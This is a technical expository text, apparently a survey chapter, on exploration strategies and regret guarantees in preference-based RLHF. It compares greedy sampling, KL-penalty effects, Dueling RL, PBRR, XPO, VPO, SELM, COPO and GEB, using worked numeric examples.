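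The condition excludes some ordinary situations. If each drug has a baseline effect that is the same for everyone, the feature vector needs an entry that always equals 1, and the condition fails. A doctor who badly underestimates one drug's baseline may then never prescribe it to anyone. The same could happen with a language model if raters like a certain response style on every prompt. Varied prompts alone would not correct a reward model that underrates the style everywhere. The theorem also covers only two arms, because a third arm can look worse than one of the others in every context.

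Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, needed much less variety because they assumed more structure. Each option has its own features in each round, but one weight vector applies to all of them, so trying any option teaches the learner about the others. The features can follow any pattern, and the same option can be best in every round, as long as the features also receive a small random perturbation each time. A greedy learner that updates in batches then does almost as well as any other algorithm. Its average regret is larger by at most a factor polynomial in log T.

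The proof shows that the greedy learner's data can be used to simulate a run of any other algorithm at a slower pace. If the simulation runs Y times slower, then after t rounds the greedy learner has at least as much information as the other algorithm had after t/Y rounds. Smaller perturbations weaken the guarantee.

Raghavan and colleagues also allow perturbations that are the same for every option in a round. These help a learner that observes rewards, but not one that only sees comparisons. If options a and b have features μ_a + ε and μ_b + ε, their difference is μ_a − μ_b because ε cancels, so a shared perturbation leaves the comparison unchanged. The perturbations have to differ between options to vary the comparisons.

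Slivkins and colleagues connect these results to self-identifiability. If each option's features vary in all directions, even slightly, and independently of the other options' features, then the rewards from any policy form a system of linear equations whose only solution is the true weight vector, which rules out decoys. But this argument requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features. If the learner knows only that similar options in similar contexts have similar rewards, decoys are common again, because data on one kind of option implies little about very different ones.

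### Exploring only after greedy learning fails

A learner usually can't check in advance whether its contexts are varied enough, so Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm checks as it runs. It starts greedy and, after an initial period, computes the smallest eigenvalue of Σ xxᵀ for each arm, summing over the contexts in which it chose that arm. If this falls below λ₀t/4 for any arm in round t, it switches permanently to an algorithm that explores. Its regret grows as log T for any number of arms, even without covariate diversity. With two arms and diverse contexts, it most likely never explores.

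The test depends only on which options the learner has tried and in what contexts, not on the rewards. It can therefore detect that learning has stalled even when this isn't apparent from the answers. In the four-option example, every answer after the first confirms the ranking, but a count would show that s2 has never come up. A language model has too many possible responses to count, so a similar test would have to measure how varied the responses' features are.

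The test also gives false alarms, because a learner has good reason to neglect a bad option. If s2 were worth only 4, the count would still be zero. Greedy-First, for example, always switches to deliberate exploration eventually if some arm is inferior in every context.

Bastani and colleagues simulated 1,000 two-armed problems in each of several scenarios. With diverse contexts, Greedy-First never switched to exploration. After they added a constant feature, it switched in 69 runs in one scenario and 139 in another. In these two scenarios, the purely greedy learner's average regret grew linearly because it failed in some runs, though it did well in the rest. An algorithm that always explored did so unnecessarily in the runs where greedy learning would have worked. Greedy-First outperformed both.

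On two of four real medical datasets, greedy learning worked well and Greedy-First stayed greedy. On a third, greedy learning got stuck and Greedy-First did best. The fourth concerned doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where a high dose is best for only a few patients. The greedy learner never prescribed the high dose and still had the lowest regret, because the dataset had too few patients for the benefits of exploration to outweigh its early losses. Bastani and colleagues expect that exploration would do better with more patients, or if mistakes on high-dose patients counted for more.

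### How a KL penalty keeps rare responses in play

The greedy learners above always pick the option with the highest estimate, but in RLHF, "greedy" often means training a policy on the current reward estimate with a KL penalty and then sampling from that policy. The resulting policy is random, and the penalty limits how rare any response can become.

The limit follows from the formula for the best policy under the penalty, π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R. Then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(R/β). Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

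exp(−R/β) ≤ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp(R/β)

This lower bound holds for any reward estimate in the range, however wrong. With R = 1 and β = 1, the policy produces every response at least 37% as often as the reference policy does. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces that minimum to about 1/22,000 of the reference policy's rate.

In the stalled example, the learner scores s1 to s4 at 1.5, 1, 2 and 6, although s2 is truly the best. Suppose the reference policy picks all four options equally often, instead of always picking s3. With β = 1, the learner's policy picks s2 with probability 0.65% and s4 with probability 96.5%. If both options in each comparison come from this policy, s2 is compared with s4 about once in 80 questions, and the learner soon gets evidence that its scores are wrong. With β = 0.1, the probability of s2 is about 2 × 10⁻²², so no rater will ever see it.

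The penalty also changes what counts as success. Suppose one of four responses is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, again with a uniform reference policy. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the best response only 48% of the time, so even a learner with zero regret explores by giving a worthless response in most rounds. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the best response 99.99% of the time, so a learner that follows it explores little by accident.

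### Logarithmic regret from greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, used the bounded ratio to prove that greedy learning needs no exploration bonus. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy produces one response and the reference policy produces the other. The learner adds the rater's choice to its data, refits the reward model, and computes the best policy under the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, its regret over T rounds is at most of the order of

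exp(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ)

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The *eluder dimension*, d, measures how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier comparisons can still mispredict a new one. Regret is measured by the penalised objective, so it includes the KL term.

Without a KL penalty, the best regret guarantee for hard problems grows as √T. The penalty improves this because it makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward estimate. A smooth objective is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small error in the estimate reduces the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the error. Without the penalty, the learner switches to a different response as soon as the estimated scores cross, and if the switch is wrong, it loses the whole difference in value between the two responses.

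If the error after t labels is 1/√t, for example, the errors over 10,000 rounds add up to about 200, but their squares add up to only about 10. The learner needs accurate scores for the responses that its own policy and the optimal policy produce. Accuracy on the reference policy's responses is enough, because the ratio of either policy to the reference policy is bounded by a fixed factor.

In simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods with exploration bonuses. At that setting exp(1/β) is only 2.7, so the experiments provide little evidence about policies that move far from their reference.

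Kang (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that even logarithmic regret makes greedy learning look slower than it is. Regret under the penalised objective reaches zero only when the learner has every response's probability right. But someone who uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses needs only the top of the ranking to be right. Kang therefore measures the reward lost by picking the response the learned reward model ranks first, and calls this *temperature-zero regret*.

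By this measure, the total loss of greedy online learning stays below a fixed bound however long it runs. With a fixed dataset of responses from the reference policy, the number of comparisons needed to bring the expected loss below ε grows only as log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε in the earlier guarantee for the whole policy.

The proof assumes that every candidate reward function scores its best response higher than all others by at least some fixed margin. A function that ranks the wrong response first must then differ noticeably from the true one, and so predict noticeably different choices by the rater. Each new label adds evidence against such a function, and the probability that it still fits best shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. The total expected loss is therefore finite.

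Such a margin is a strong assumption for language models, because two paraphrases of the best answer would violate it. Kang replies that users may not reliably notice very small differences. In a simulation with six responses and a uniform reference policy, the top-ranked response was almost always the correct one well before round 100. But Kang had selected a problem in which the best response led by at least 0.27 in every context, and β was never below a third.

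### Fast rates with exponential constants

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and refits that policy to all the labels so far. For any β below about 0.087, they proved that there is a problem with just two responses, and a reference policy, on which online DPO can fail for a very long time. With a probability that does not shrink as β falls, every policy it produces is at least 1/8 short of the optimum for the first

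½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, cite this result as a reason to add exploration bonuses.

Passive sampling has trouble when the reference policy almost never produces the better response. If β is small, such a response can be worth choosing despite the KL penalty. The penalty for always giving a response with reference probability p is β · log(1/p). If p = exp(−1/(8β)), the penalty is 1/8 whatever β is. At β = 0.01, this p is about one in 270,000, and switching to the response is still worthwhile if its reward is higher by more than 1/8. As β falls, rarer responses become worth finding, but passive sampling gets no better at finding them.

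Xie and colleagues use the same penalised objective as Wu and colleagues, but their results conflict because the theorems hold different quantities fixed. Wu and colleagues fix β and let the number of rounds grow, which leaves exp(1/β) as a constant factor. At β = 0.01 that constant is about 3 × 10⁴³, so their bound is uninformative for any realistic amount of training. They acknowledge the factor and leave open whether it is necessary. The example with two responses suggests that some exponential factor is necessary, at least without a good reference policy.

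Kang's result also covers online DPO, which makes it seem even harder to reconcile with this one, but its fixed bound still allows an enormous total loss. For pairwise comparisons, the bound grows at least as fast as exp(8B/β), where B is the largest possible absolute reward after rewards are shifted to average zero under the reference policy. With B = 1, exp(8B/β) is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 6 × 10³⁴ at β = 0.1.

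| | Measure of loss | Where the two responses come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Shortfall in reward minus KL penalty | One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | Total loss grows as log T, with a factor of exp(1/β) |
| Xie and colleagues | Shortfall in reward minus KL penalty | Both from the current policy | On some problems, a shortfall of at least 1/8 for up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds |
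| Kang | Reward lost by using the top-ranked response | Both from the current policy | Total loss stays bounded, but the bound grows at least as fast as exp(8B/β) |

Where the second response comes from can matter more than β. In the stalled example with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, a learner that draws both responses from its own policy never sees s2. If it draws the second from the reference policy, as Wu and colleagues do, s2 appears in a quarter of all questions, almost always against s4, so the stall is likely to end within a few questions. This learner doesn't need to estimate its own uncertainty, but it isn't purely passive, because half of its responses come from a policy that its mistakes cannot affect.

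This works only if the reference policy produces good responses often enough. In Xie and colleagues' problem it almost never does, so sampling from it directly would hardly help. In the original four-option example, the reference policy always picks s3. Its probability of picking s2 is zero, and multiplying zero by exp(R/β) still gives zero, so no value of β brings s2 into a comparison. Because the KL penalty for picking s2 is infinite, a learner that always picks s3 has no regret under the penalised objective, even though it gives up 7 points a round.

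## How does an exploration bonus find the comparisons that matter?

If a learner's own policy and its reference policy both give the best option little or no probability, the learner has to seek that option out. The usual method is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The learner estimates each option's value, adds an *exploration bonus* that is larger the less it knows about the option, and picks the option with the highest total. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie and colleagues explain that optimism is appealing because the guess is either right, and the learner gets a high reward, or wrong, and the result improves the next estimate.

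In the four-option example, the stalled learner scores s2 at 1 and s4 at 6, although their true rewards are 10 and 5. It will try s2 only if the bonus for s2 exceeds the bonus for s4 by more than 5 points. Suppose the bonus is 10/√(n + 1), where n is the number of comparisons that have included the option. No comparison has included s2, so its score plus bonus is 11. After one comparison, the total for s4 is 13.1, so the learner picks s4 again. After four comparisons, the total for s4 is 10.5, so the learner tries s2.

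A smaller bonus can fail completely. With 5/√(n + 1), the total for s2 stays at 6 and the total for s4 stays slightly above it, so the stall never ends. Many bandit algorithms avoid this by slowly increasing the bonus of a rarely chosen option as the total number of rounds grows.

The learner also needs to compare s2 with the right alternative. A win over the reference policy's s3 would not show whether s2 is better than s4, which also beats s3. The learner therefore needs to estimate its uncertainty about each pair.

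### Uncertainty about pairs

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, worked out such a method for reinforcement learning. They describe each trajectory τ by a list of d known features, φ(τ), and assume that its score is φ(τ) · w\*, where w\* is an unknown list of weights. The features can describe the trajectory as a whole, such as whether a robot ever returned to its starting point, so the score need not be a sum of rewards for single steps. Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model:

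P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ((φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)) · w\*)

A label therefore carries information about w\* only along the *feature difference* x = φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂). To keep track of which directions the labels have covered, the learner adds up the differences in a matrix:

V_t = κλI + Σ x xᵀ

The sum runs over all comparisons before round t. I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant that keeps the estimates stable, and κ measures how flat the logistic curve can get, which matters for the guarantee below. The uncertainty about any difference z is then

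‖z‖ = √(zᵀ V_t⁻¹ z)

This is small if past comparisons often pointed in the direction of z, and large if they did not.

For example, the answers in the previous section have two features, politeness and detail. Each is +1 or −1, and their true weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose raters have compared a polite, brief answer with a rude, brief one 25 times. The feature difference is (2, 0) each time, so each comparison adds 4 to the top-left entry of V_t and leaves the other entries unchanged. If κλ = 1, the diagonal entries of V_t are 101 and 1, and the other entries are zero.

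| Pair | Feature difference | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and brief, rude and brief | (2, 0) | 0.20 |
| Polite and detailed, polite and brief | (0, 2) | 2.00 |
| Polite and brief, rude and detailed | (2, −2) | 2.01 |

The learner has a lot of information about politeness and none about detail. A single comparison of the two polite answers would reduce the uncertainty about detail from 2.00 to 0.89. However, the most uncertain pair includes a rude answer, even though there is already good evidence that rudeness makes an answer worse. Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone would keep using labels on bad answers.

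### Policies that could still be best

Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out the policies that are clearly inferior. They fit the weights to the labels with the usual cross-entropy loss and a small penalty on large weights, which gives an estimate w_t. Around it they draw a *confidence set*, which contains all weights w with

‖w − w_t‖_V ≤ 2κβ_t

The distance ‖·‖_V uses V_t instead of its inverse, so the set is narrow in directions with many comparisons and long in directions with few. The radius β_t grows slowly, roughly as √(log t). With high probability, the set contains the true weights in every round.

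Each policy π also has features φ(π), the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories it produces. The learner keeps a policy π₁ in the set Π_t of *potentially optimal policies* if, for every other policy π,

(φ(π₁) − φ(π)) · w_t + γ_t ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π)‖ ≥ 0

The first term is the estimated lead of π₁ over π. The second is a bonus for uncertainty about that lead, with a width γ_t slightly larger than the radius of the confidence set. A policy drops out only if another policy's estimated lead over it exceeds this bonus.

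Suppose the estimated weights for politeness and detail are 0.8 and −0.1, and γ_t = 1. The polite, detailed answer scores 0.2 below the polite, brief one, but the uncertainty in that difference is 2.00, so it stays in the set. The rude, brief answer scores 1.6 below the polite, brief one with an uncertainty of 0.20, so it drops out. The rude, detailed answer drops out in the same way, because it scores 1.6 below the polite, detailed one.

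From the remaining policies, the learner picks the pair whose difference it is least certain about. Here only the two polite answers remain. Comparing them has a regret of 0.2, the average amount by which the two fall short of the best answer. Comparing the polite, brief answer with the rude, detailed one would have a regret of 1.0 and give hardly more information about detail.

Policies are random, so the two trajectories a rater sees may differ more or less than their policies do on average. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore keep a second matrix built from the average features φ(π), use it to choose the pair, and widen γ_t to cover the mismatch. Their proof requires a very conservative width. For a run of 100 rounds in this two-feature example, it would be well over 100 instead of 1, and the learner would need thousands of comparisons to rule out the rude answers.

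### Why regret grows as √T

The proof that this method works relates each round's regret to u_t, the uncertainty about the chosen pair:

1. With high probability, the best policy π\* is always in Π_t.
2. Any other policy in Π_t trails π\* by at most γ_t times the uncertainty about their difference, according to the estimated weights. Otherwise π\* would have ruled it out. The true gap can be larger than the estimated one, but by no more than the same amount again.
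3. The learner chose the most uncertain pair in Π_t, so the uncertainty about either chosen policy's gap to π\* is at most u_t. The round's regret is therefore at most 2γ_t u_t.
4. Every comparison makes its own direction more certain, so the learner cannot keep finding pairs with high uncertainty. The sum of u_t² over T rounds is at most 2d · log(1 + TB/(κd)), where B is the largest possible length of a feature vector.
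5. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of u_t is at most the square root of T times the sum of u_t².

Since γ_t grows as √d, the total regret grows as d√T, apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm for this kind of problem can do much better in general, because known lower bounds for bandits with linear rewards also grow as d√T. The numbers of states and actions do not appear in the upper bound.

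The constant κ does appear, and it can be very large. It is the largest value of 1/σ′, the inverse slope of the logistic curve, over the possible score gaps. If no gap exceeds 1, κ is about 5. If gaps can reach 10, as between s2 and s1, κ is about 22,000, which reflects how hard large gaps are to measure.

So far, the effects of actions on the environment have been known, so the learner can compute φ(π) for any policy. Pacchiano and colleagues also cover the case where the learner has to learn these effects. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state, and gives policies a further bonus for reaching state-action pairs it has rarely tried. The regret still grows as √T, but it also grows with the numbers of states and actions.

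### PBRR's fallback

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built the same machinery into the optional fallback of PBRR, their reward-repair method. In each round, the fallback checks whether the usual comparison, between the learned policy and the reference policy, is informative enough. If f(π₁, π₂) stands for the uncertainty about the difference between two policies, PBRR keeps its default comparison only if both policies are in Π_t and

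C₁ · f(learned policy, reference policy) > the largest f for any pair in Π_t

Otherwise PBRR compares the most uncertain pair in Π_t, as Pacchiano and colleagues do. With C₁ = 4, for instance, it accepts a comparison with just over a quarter of the maximum uncertainty.

An example with only s2, s3 and s4 shows how this ends the stall. Each option has its own feature, κλ = 1, and all three are still in Π_t. After n comparisons of s4 with s3, the uncertainty about a pair that includes s2 is √(1 + 1.5n) times the uncertainty about s4 and s3. With C₁ = 4, the fallback takes over after ten comparisons, when the two uncertainties are 1.23 and 0.31, and the next comparison includes s2. The same switch happens after two comparisons with C₁ = 2 and after 66 with C₁ = 10.

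The fallback may start sooner than this, because the reference policy has to be in Π_t. Once the learner is confident that s4 is better than s3, s3 drops out of Π_t because it can no longer be the best option. From then on, PBRR always compares the most uncertain pair. A reference policy that is clearly worse than the learned one is therefore useful only at the beginning, even though it may still reveal errors in the proxy.

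For a known environment and a reward that is linear in known features, Theorem 4.1 of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues bounds the regret by an amount of the order of

C₁ · (κ√λ W + √d + BW√d) · √(Td)

where W is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector w\*, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Their Theorem 4.2 extends the result to an unknown environment. The proofs follow those of Pacchiano and colleagues, except that the chosen pair may have only 1/C₁ of the maximum uncertainty. This multiplies the bound on each round's regret by C₁. Because average regret shrinks as 1/√T, a learner with C₁ = 4 may need 16 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average.

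The theorem shows that some comparisons with the reference policy do limited harm, but it doesn't show that they help. The bound is never better than the one for always comparing the most uncertain pair, and it is the same whether the proxy is almost perfect or useless. The evidence that these comparisons help comes from PBRR's experiments, which switch off the fallback by setting C₁ = 0. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this because they could not compute Π_t for their tasks, where the true reward is not linear in any features the designer is likely to know.

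### Optimism for language models

The problem is even harder with language models. A learner cannot compare every possible policy with every other, and a neural network's features change as it trains, so there is no fixed matrix V_t. In control tasks, researchers often use the disagreement between several reward models as the bonus instead. Another approach builds optimism into the fitting of the reward, so it needs no measure of uncertainty.

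Many reward functions usually fit the labels about equally well. An optimistic learner picks the one with the highest achievable value. In the stalled example, where s2 could be worth 4 or 10, it assumes 10 and tries s2. If s2 is worth only 4, the next labels contradict that assumption and the learner drops it.

Xie and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO). It is a small change to online DPO. In each round, the current policy produces one response and the reference policy produces the other, ỹ. After the rater's choice, the learner finds the policy π that minimises

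α Σ log π(ỹ | x) + DPO loss

The sum runs over all responses the reference policy has produced so far, and α ≥ 0 sets the strength of the optimism. Since the learner minimises this expression, the added term lowers the probability of those responses.

At first sight, making known responses less likely seems an odd way to look for good new ones. The explanation lies in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which implies that for every response y,

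V(x) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

V(x) is the highest value that any policy can reach on the prompt x, after subtracting the penalty. The formula gives the same V(x) for every response y. If we use a response from the reference policy and set its reward to zero, a lower probability π(y | x) means a higher V(x). A policy that rarely gives this familiar response therefore implies a reward function under which some other response is better.

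For example, suppose the reference policy picks s3 97% of the time and each of the other options 1% of the time, with β = 1. Set the reward of s3 to 0. The labels imply a reward of 2 for s4 and, say, −3 for s1, but nobody has compared s2. If the learner estimates the reward of s2 as −1, the best policy picks s3 93% of the time and has a value of 0.05. If it estimates 7, the best policy picks s3 8% of the time and has a value of 2.49. Both estimates fit the labels equally well, so the added term makes the learner choose 7, and the new policy picks s2 91% of the time.

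Raising the score of s4 would also make s3 less likely, but would worsen the fit to the labels on s4 and s3. The exploration bonus therefore mainly raises the score of s2, which the labels don't constrain. Rewards need an upper limit, since otherwise the learner could raise the score of s2 forever.

As labels on an option accumulate, the optimism about it fades. Take just two responses, A and B, with β = 1, where the reference policy has produced A in all N rounds so far and raters have compared A with B in n of them. Setting the derivative of XPO's objective to zero shows that the fitted probability of B beating A exceeds the observed frequency by

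α · (N/n) · π(B)

With α = 0.01 and 100 rounds, this is at most 10 percentage points after 10 comparisons of the two, and at most 1 point after 100 comparisons. XPO therefore behaves like a method that counts comparisons, although it doesn't store a count.

### What XPO guarantees

Xie and colleagues proved that XPO avoids the exponential delay that online DPO can suffer when the reference policy almost never produces the better of two responses. After T rounds, the best of the policies it has produced falls short of the optimum by at most an amount of the order of

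(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |Π| the number of candidate policies, and δ the probability that the bound fails. V_max limits how far any candidate policy π can move from the reference policy π_ref, with |log(π/π_ref)| at most V_max/β. The number of rounds XPO needs to come within ε of the optimum grows as C_cov/ε².

The *coverability* C_cov is the smallest number C for which some distribution μ produces every response at least 1/C times as often as any candidate policy does. The learner doesn't need to know μ. In the two-response problem, C_cov is at most 2 because μ can choose each response half the time. Guarantees for passive sampling depend instead on coverage by the reference policy, which in that problem gets exponentially worse as β shrinks.

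For a language model, coverability could still be enormous. If the candidate policies could favour any response, C_cov would equal the number of possible responses, which is 10⁵⁰⁰ for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. C_cov is small only if the candidates' responses largely overlap. The factor exp(2R_max) comes from the Bradley-Terry model, like κ in Dueling RL. Xie and colleagues note that all earlier guarantees of this kind had a similar factor.

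The theorem also assumes that the candidates include the optimal policy and that the learner minimises XPO's objective exactly. Minimising it exactly is hard because the added term makes the objective non-convex, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution. Xie and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as β approaches zero, where exploration matters most.

XPO's guarantee holds if the second response comes from the reference policy, any other fixed policy, or a policy chosen at random from all the learner's earlier ones. But if both responses came from the current policy, XPO could fail to explore at small β, even with a reference policy that covers good responses well.

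### What other bonuses reward

Two other groups published very similar methods at about the same time. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO, and *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later proposed COPO, which again uses an explicit bonus for rare responses.

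| Method | What the added term favours | Largest factor in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | Policies that rarely give the reference policy's responses | exp(2R_max), where R_max is the largest reward |
| VPO (Cen and colleagues) | Reward functions whose best policy has a high value | exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward weights |
| SELM (Zhang and colleagues) | Reward functions whose best policy has a large lead over the reference policy | exp(R), where R is the largest log-ratio between a candidate policy and the reference policy |
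| COPO (Bai and colleagues) | Policies that give responses rarely seen in the data | About exp(B), where B limits the size of the reward weights |

VPO starts from the reward function and subtracts α times the value of its best policy from the cross-entropy loss. This raises a difficulty: the labels leave the absolute level of the scores open, so the learner could raise the value without limit and learn nothing. Cen and colleagues therefore require the average reward of a fixed *calibration policy* to be zero. By the same formula for V(x), the value then equals

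−β · E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

with y drawn from the calibration policy. If that is the reference policy, VPO adds essentially the same term as XPO. Choosing a different one changes which responses the learner treats as familiar and moves away from.

VPO also works with a fixed dataset, where the learner cannot test its guesses. For this setting, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the term, which makes the learner pessimistic and keeps it near the calibration policy.

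Unlike XPO, VPO draws both responses from the current policy, and its regret bound grows exponentially as β shrinks. With C = 1, the exponential factor is about 160,000 at β = 0.1 and 2 × 10⁴⁴ at β = 0.01. Cen and colleagues tested the method at β = 1 on a bandit with ten options. With a suitable α, its regret was slightly higher than that of plain reward fitting for the first 100 iterations but lower in the long run.

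SELM starts from a simpler idea, which is to favour reward functions that give some response a very high score. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average score of the reference policy's responses and add a KL penalty, which gives the same log-probability term. In their training runs, they replace the reference policy with the newest policy after each iteration, so the term pushes the model away from what it has just been producing. The version in their proof is closer to XPO. They found that a very small α, such as 0.0001, made almost no difference, while a large one made the model too optimistic to learn well.

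Bai and colleagues object that such methods mostly use the model's own probabilities to make it differ from earlier versions, without regard to how confident the learned reward is. XPO does come with a guarantee, but its term never measures that confidence directly. COPO starts instead from the uncertainty bonus for linear rewards, the counterpart of the one in Dueling RL. If every pair of prompt and response has its own feature, they show that this bonus reduces to

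1/√(N(x, y) + λ)

where N(x, y) is the number of times the response y to the prompt x appears in the data. COPO adds α times the average of this bonus over the policy's responses to the quantity that training maximises.

For long responses, nearly every exact count would be zero or one, so COPO estimates a count with a small neural network trained to predict coin flips. Each time a response enters the data, the learner labels it with random values of +1 or −1, and the network is trained to predict them from the language model's internal features. For a response that has appeared m times, the best prediction is the average of m coin flips, and the square of that average has an expected value of 1/m. A response seen once gives 1, and one seen a hundred times gives about 0.01. Using many coins at once makes the estimate less noisy. Similar responses have similar features, so a paraphrase of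 a common answer also gets a low bonus.

A count would lead the learner straight to s2 in the four-option example, but it only tracks how often a single response has appeared, whereas V_t tracks which pairs have been compared. Suppose raters have compared A with B a thousand times and C with D a thousand times. All four counts are high, so COPO's bonus is close to zero for each response. With a separate feature for each response and κλ = 1, the uncertainty about A and B has fallen from 1.41 to 0.03, but the uncertainty about A and C is still 1. Dueling RL would compare A with C next, provided both could still be the best.

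## Why do some exploration bonuses fail to explore?

An exploration bonus works only if it changes the policy and the new policy leads to questions that resolve the learner's uncertainty. In 2025, three groups argued that XPO, VPO and SELM, the optimistic methods for language models, can fail to meet one or both conditions. Each group identified a different cause and proposed its own fix.

### A bonus that cancels out

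The optimistic methods favour reward functions whose best policy has a high value. Li and colleagues, who propose a replacement called General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), show that this idea has no effect under a KL penalty if one applies it literally. The value of the best policy for a reward r on the prompt x is

V(x) = max over π of { E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) } = β log E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

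where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. The second expression comes from inserting the formula for the best policy. DPO represents a reward function by the policy it leads to, with r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Inserting this gives

V(x) = β log E_ref[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = β log Σ π(y | x) = β log 1 = 0

The reference probabilities cancel, and the policy's probabilities add up to 1. The bonus is therefore zero for every policy, so training with it is the same as training with plain DPO.

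This result depends on the zero point chosen for the rewards. The full formula for r also contains V(x). DPO drops this term, which shifts every reward function so that its best value is zero and removes the differences in best value that the bonus should compare. In the previous section's example, an optimistic learner rated s2 at 7 instead of −1 because that rating gave the best policy a higher value. After DPO's shift, the best policy's value is zero under both ratings, so the learner has no reason to prefer either.

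The published algorithms avoid the cancellation because they fix the zero point in other ways. VPO, for example, sets the average reward of its calibration policy to zero. Li and colleagues accept that these methods work in practice under a KL penalty. They object that VPO's implementation replaces the calibration policy with rejected responses, whose average reward need not be zero. They also point out that the adjustments do not carry over to other penalties.

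Under some other penalties, the uncorrected bonus is worse than useless. *Forward KL* swaps the two policies in the KL formula. The bonus then becomes, apart from constants,

E_ref[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

This bonus is largest when π equals π_ref, so it pulls the policy back towards the responses that the reference policy already favours. XPO lowers the log-probability of those responses and this bonus raises it, so the same derivation with a different penalty has produced XPO's term with the opposite sign. The Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, leads to E_ref[√(π/π_ref)], which is also largest when π equals π_ref. In the example, this expectation is 1 for the reference policy and 0.38 for a policy that picks s2 91% of the time.

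### What GEB changes

Li and colleagues require that a bonus push less towards a response the more often earlier policies would have produced it. In practice they let the reference policy stand in for the earlier ones. To meet the requirement, they add a term that depends on the reference policy to the reward inside the bonus. Under a KL penalty, the result simplifies to

bonus = β · E_ref[u]

where the designer chooses the function u, within some limits. The failed bonus corresponds to u = π/π_ref, whose average is always 1. GEB uses functions that fall as π rises and do not divide by π_ref, such as u = 2 − π. For the two policies in the example, the average of u is 1.91 if the policy mostly picks s2 and 1.10 if it mostly picks s3, so the learner again has a reason to try s2.

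XPO's term is the special case u = 1 − log π, so under a KL penalty GEB pushes the policy in the same way as XPO, but with a different strength at each probability. It also shares XPO's main limitation, since it moves the policy away from familiar responses without measuring which comparisons raters have already answered.

Li and colleagues trained two language models, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B-SFT, for three rounds with a reward model as the rater. Under the KL penalty, the three versions of GEB beat the untrained Mistral model in 79.7% to 81.0% of comparisons, compared with 78.4% for iterative DPO and 79.7% for XPO. On Llama, GEB reached 74.3% to 75.0%, DPO 73.1% and XPO 72.4%. Under the Hellinger penalty, the uncorrected bonus did worse than no bonus, by one point on Mistral and three on Llama. Under forward KL, the uncorrected bonus did worse than no bonus on Mistral but slightly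 better on Llama.

Over five repeated runs, GEB outperformed DPO in all 18 combinations of model, penalty and version, with p below 0.05 in 13 of them. The gains were small, and the responses became only slightly more varied, with the share of distinct four-word sequences rising from 84.2% to at most 84.5%.

The advantage was larger where good responses were rare. Li and colleagues dropped every math problem that the model Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two tries, which left about 12,000 of 17,000, and used a program to check answers. On separate problems from the 2025 AIME, an American competition, at least one of sixteen attempts succeeded 23% of the time after DPO and 28% to 29% of the time after GEB. In a simulated bandit with 1,000 arms and a best arm that the initial policy almost never chose, DPO settled on a worse arm, while all three versions of GEB found the best one. Neither test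 included XPO, VPO or SELM, so the results are stronger evidence for exploration than for GEB's particular formula.

### The right option against the wrong opponent

A bonus that changes the policy can still lead to useless questions. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* gives an example with three options. A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0. The reference policy picks all three equally often, and VPO's calibration policy picks A more than half the time.

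VPO draws both responses from its current policy, which starts out uniform. With probability 4/9, the first pair excludes A, and the label carries information only about B and C. VPO then selects rewards that fit this label and give some policy the largest possible lead over the calibration policy. Since the calibration policy mostly picks A, the lead is largest when A is assumed to be worthless and B or C to have the highest possible reward. The next policy therefore picks B or C almost every time, and the next label again concerns only those two.

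VPO treats A as the familiar option because the calibration policy often picks it, although no rater has ever seen A. B and C are attractive because their lead over A is uncertain, but comparing B with C does not reduce that uncertainty. Making the bonus stronger or weaker would not help. The labels contain no information about A, so even a small bonus determines A's score.

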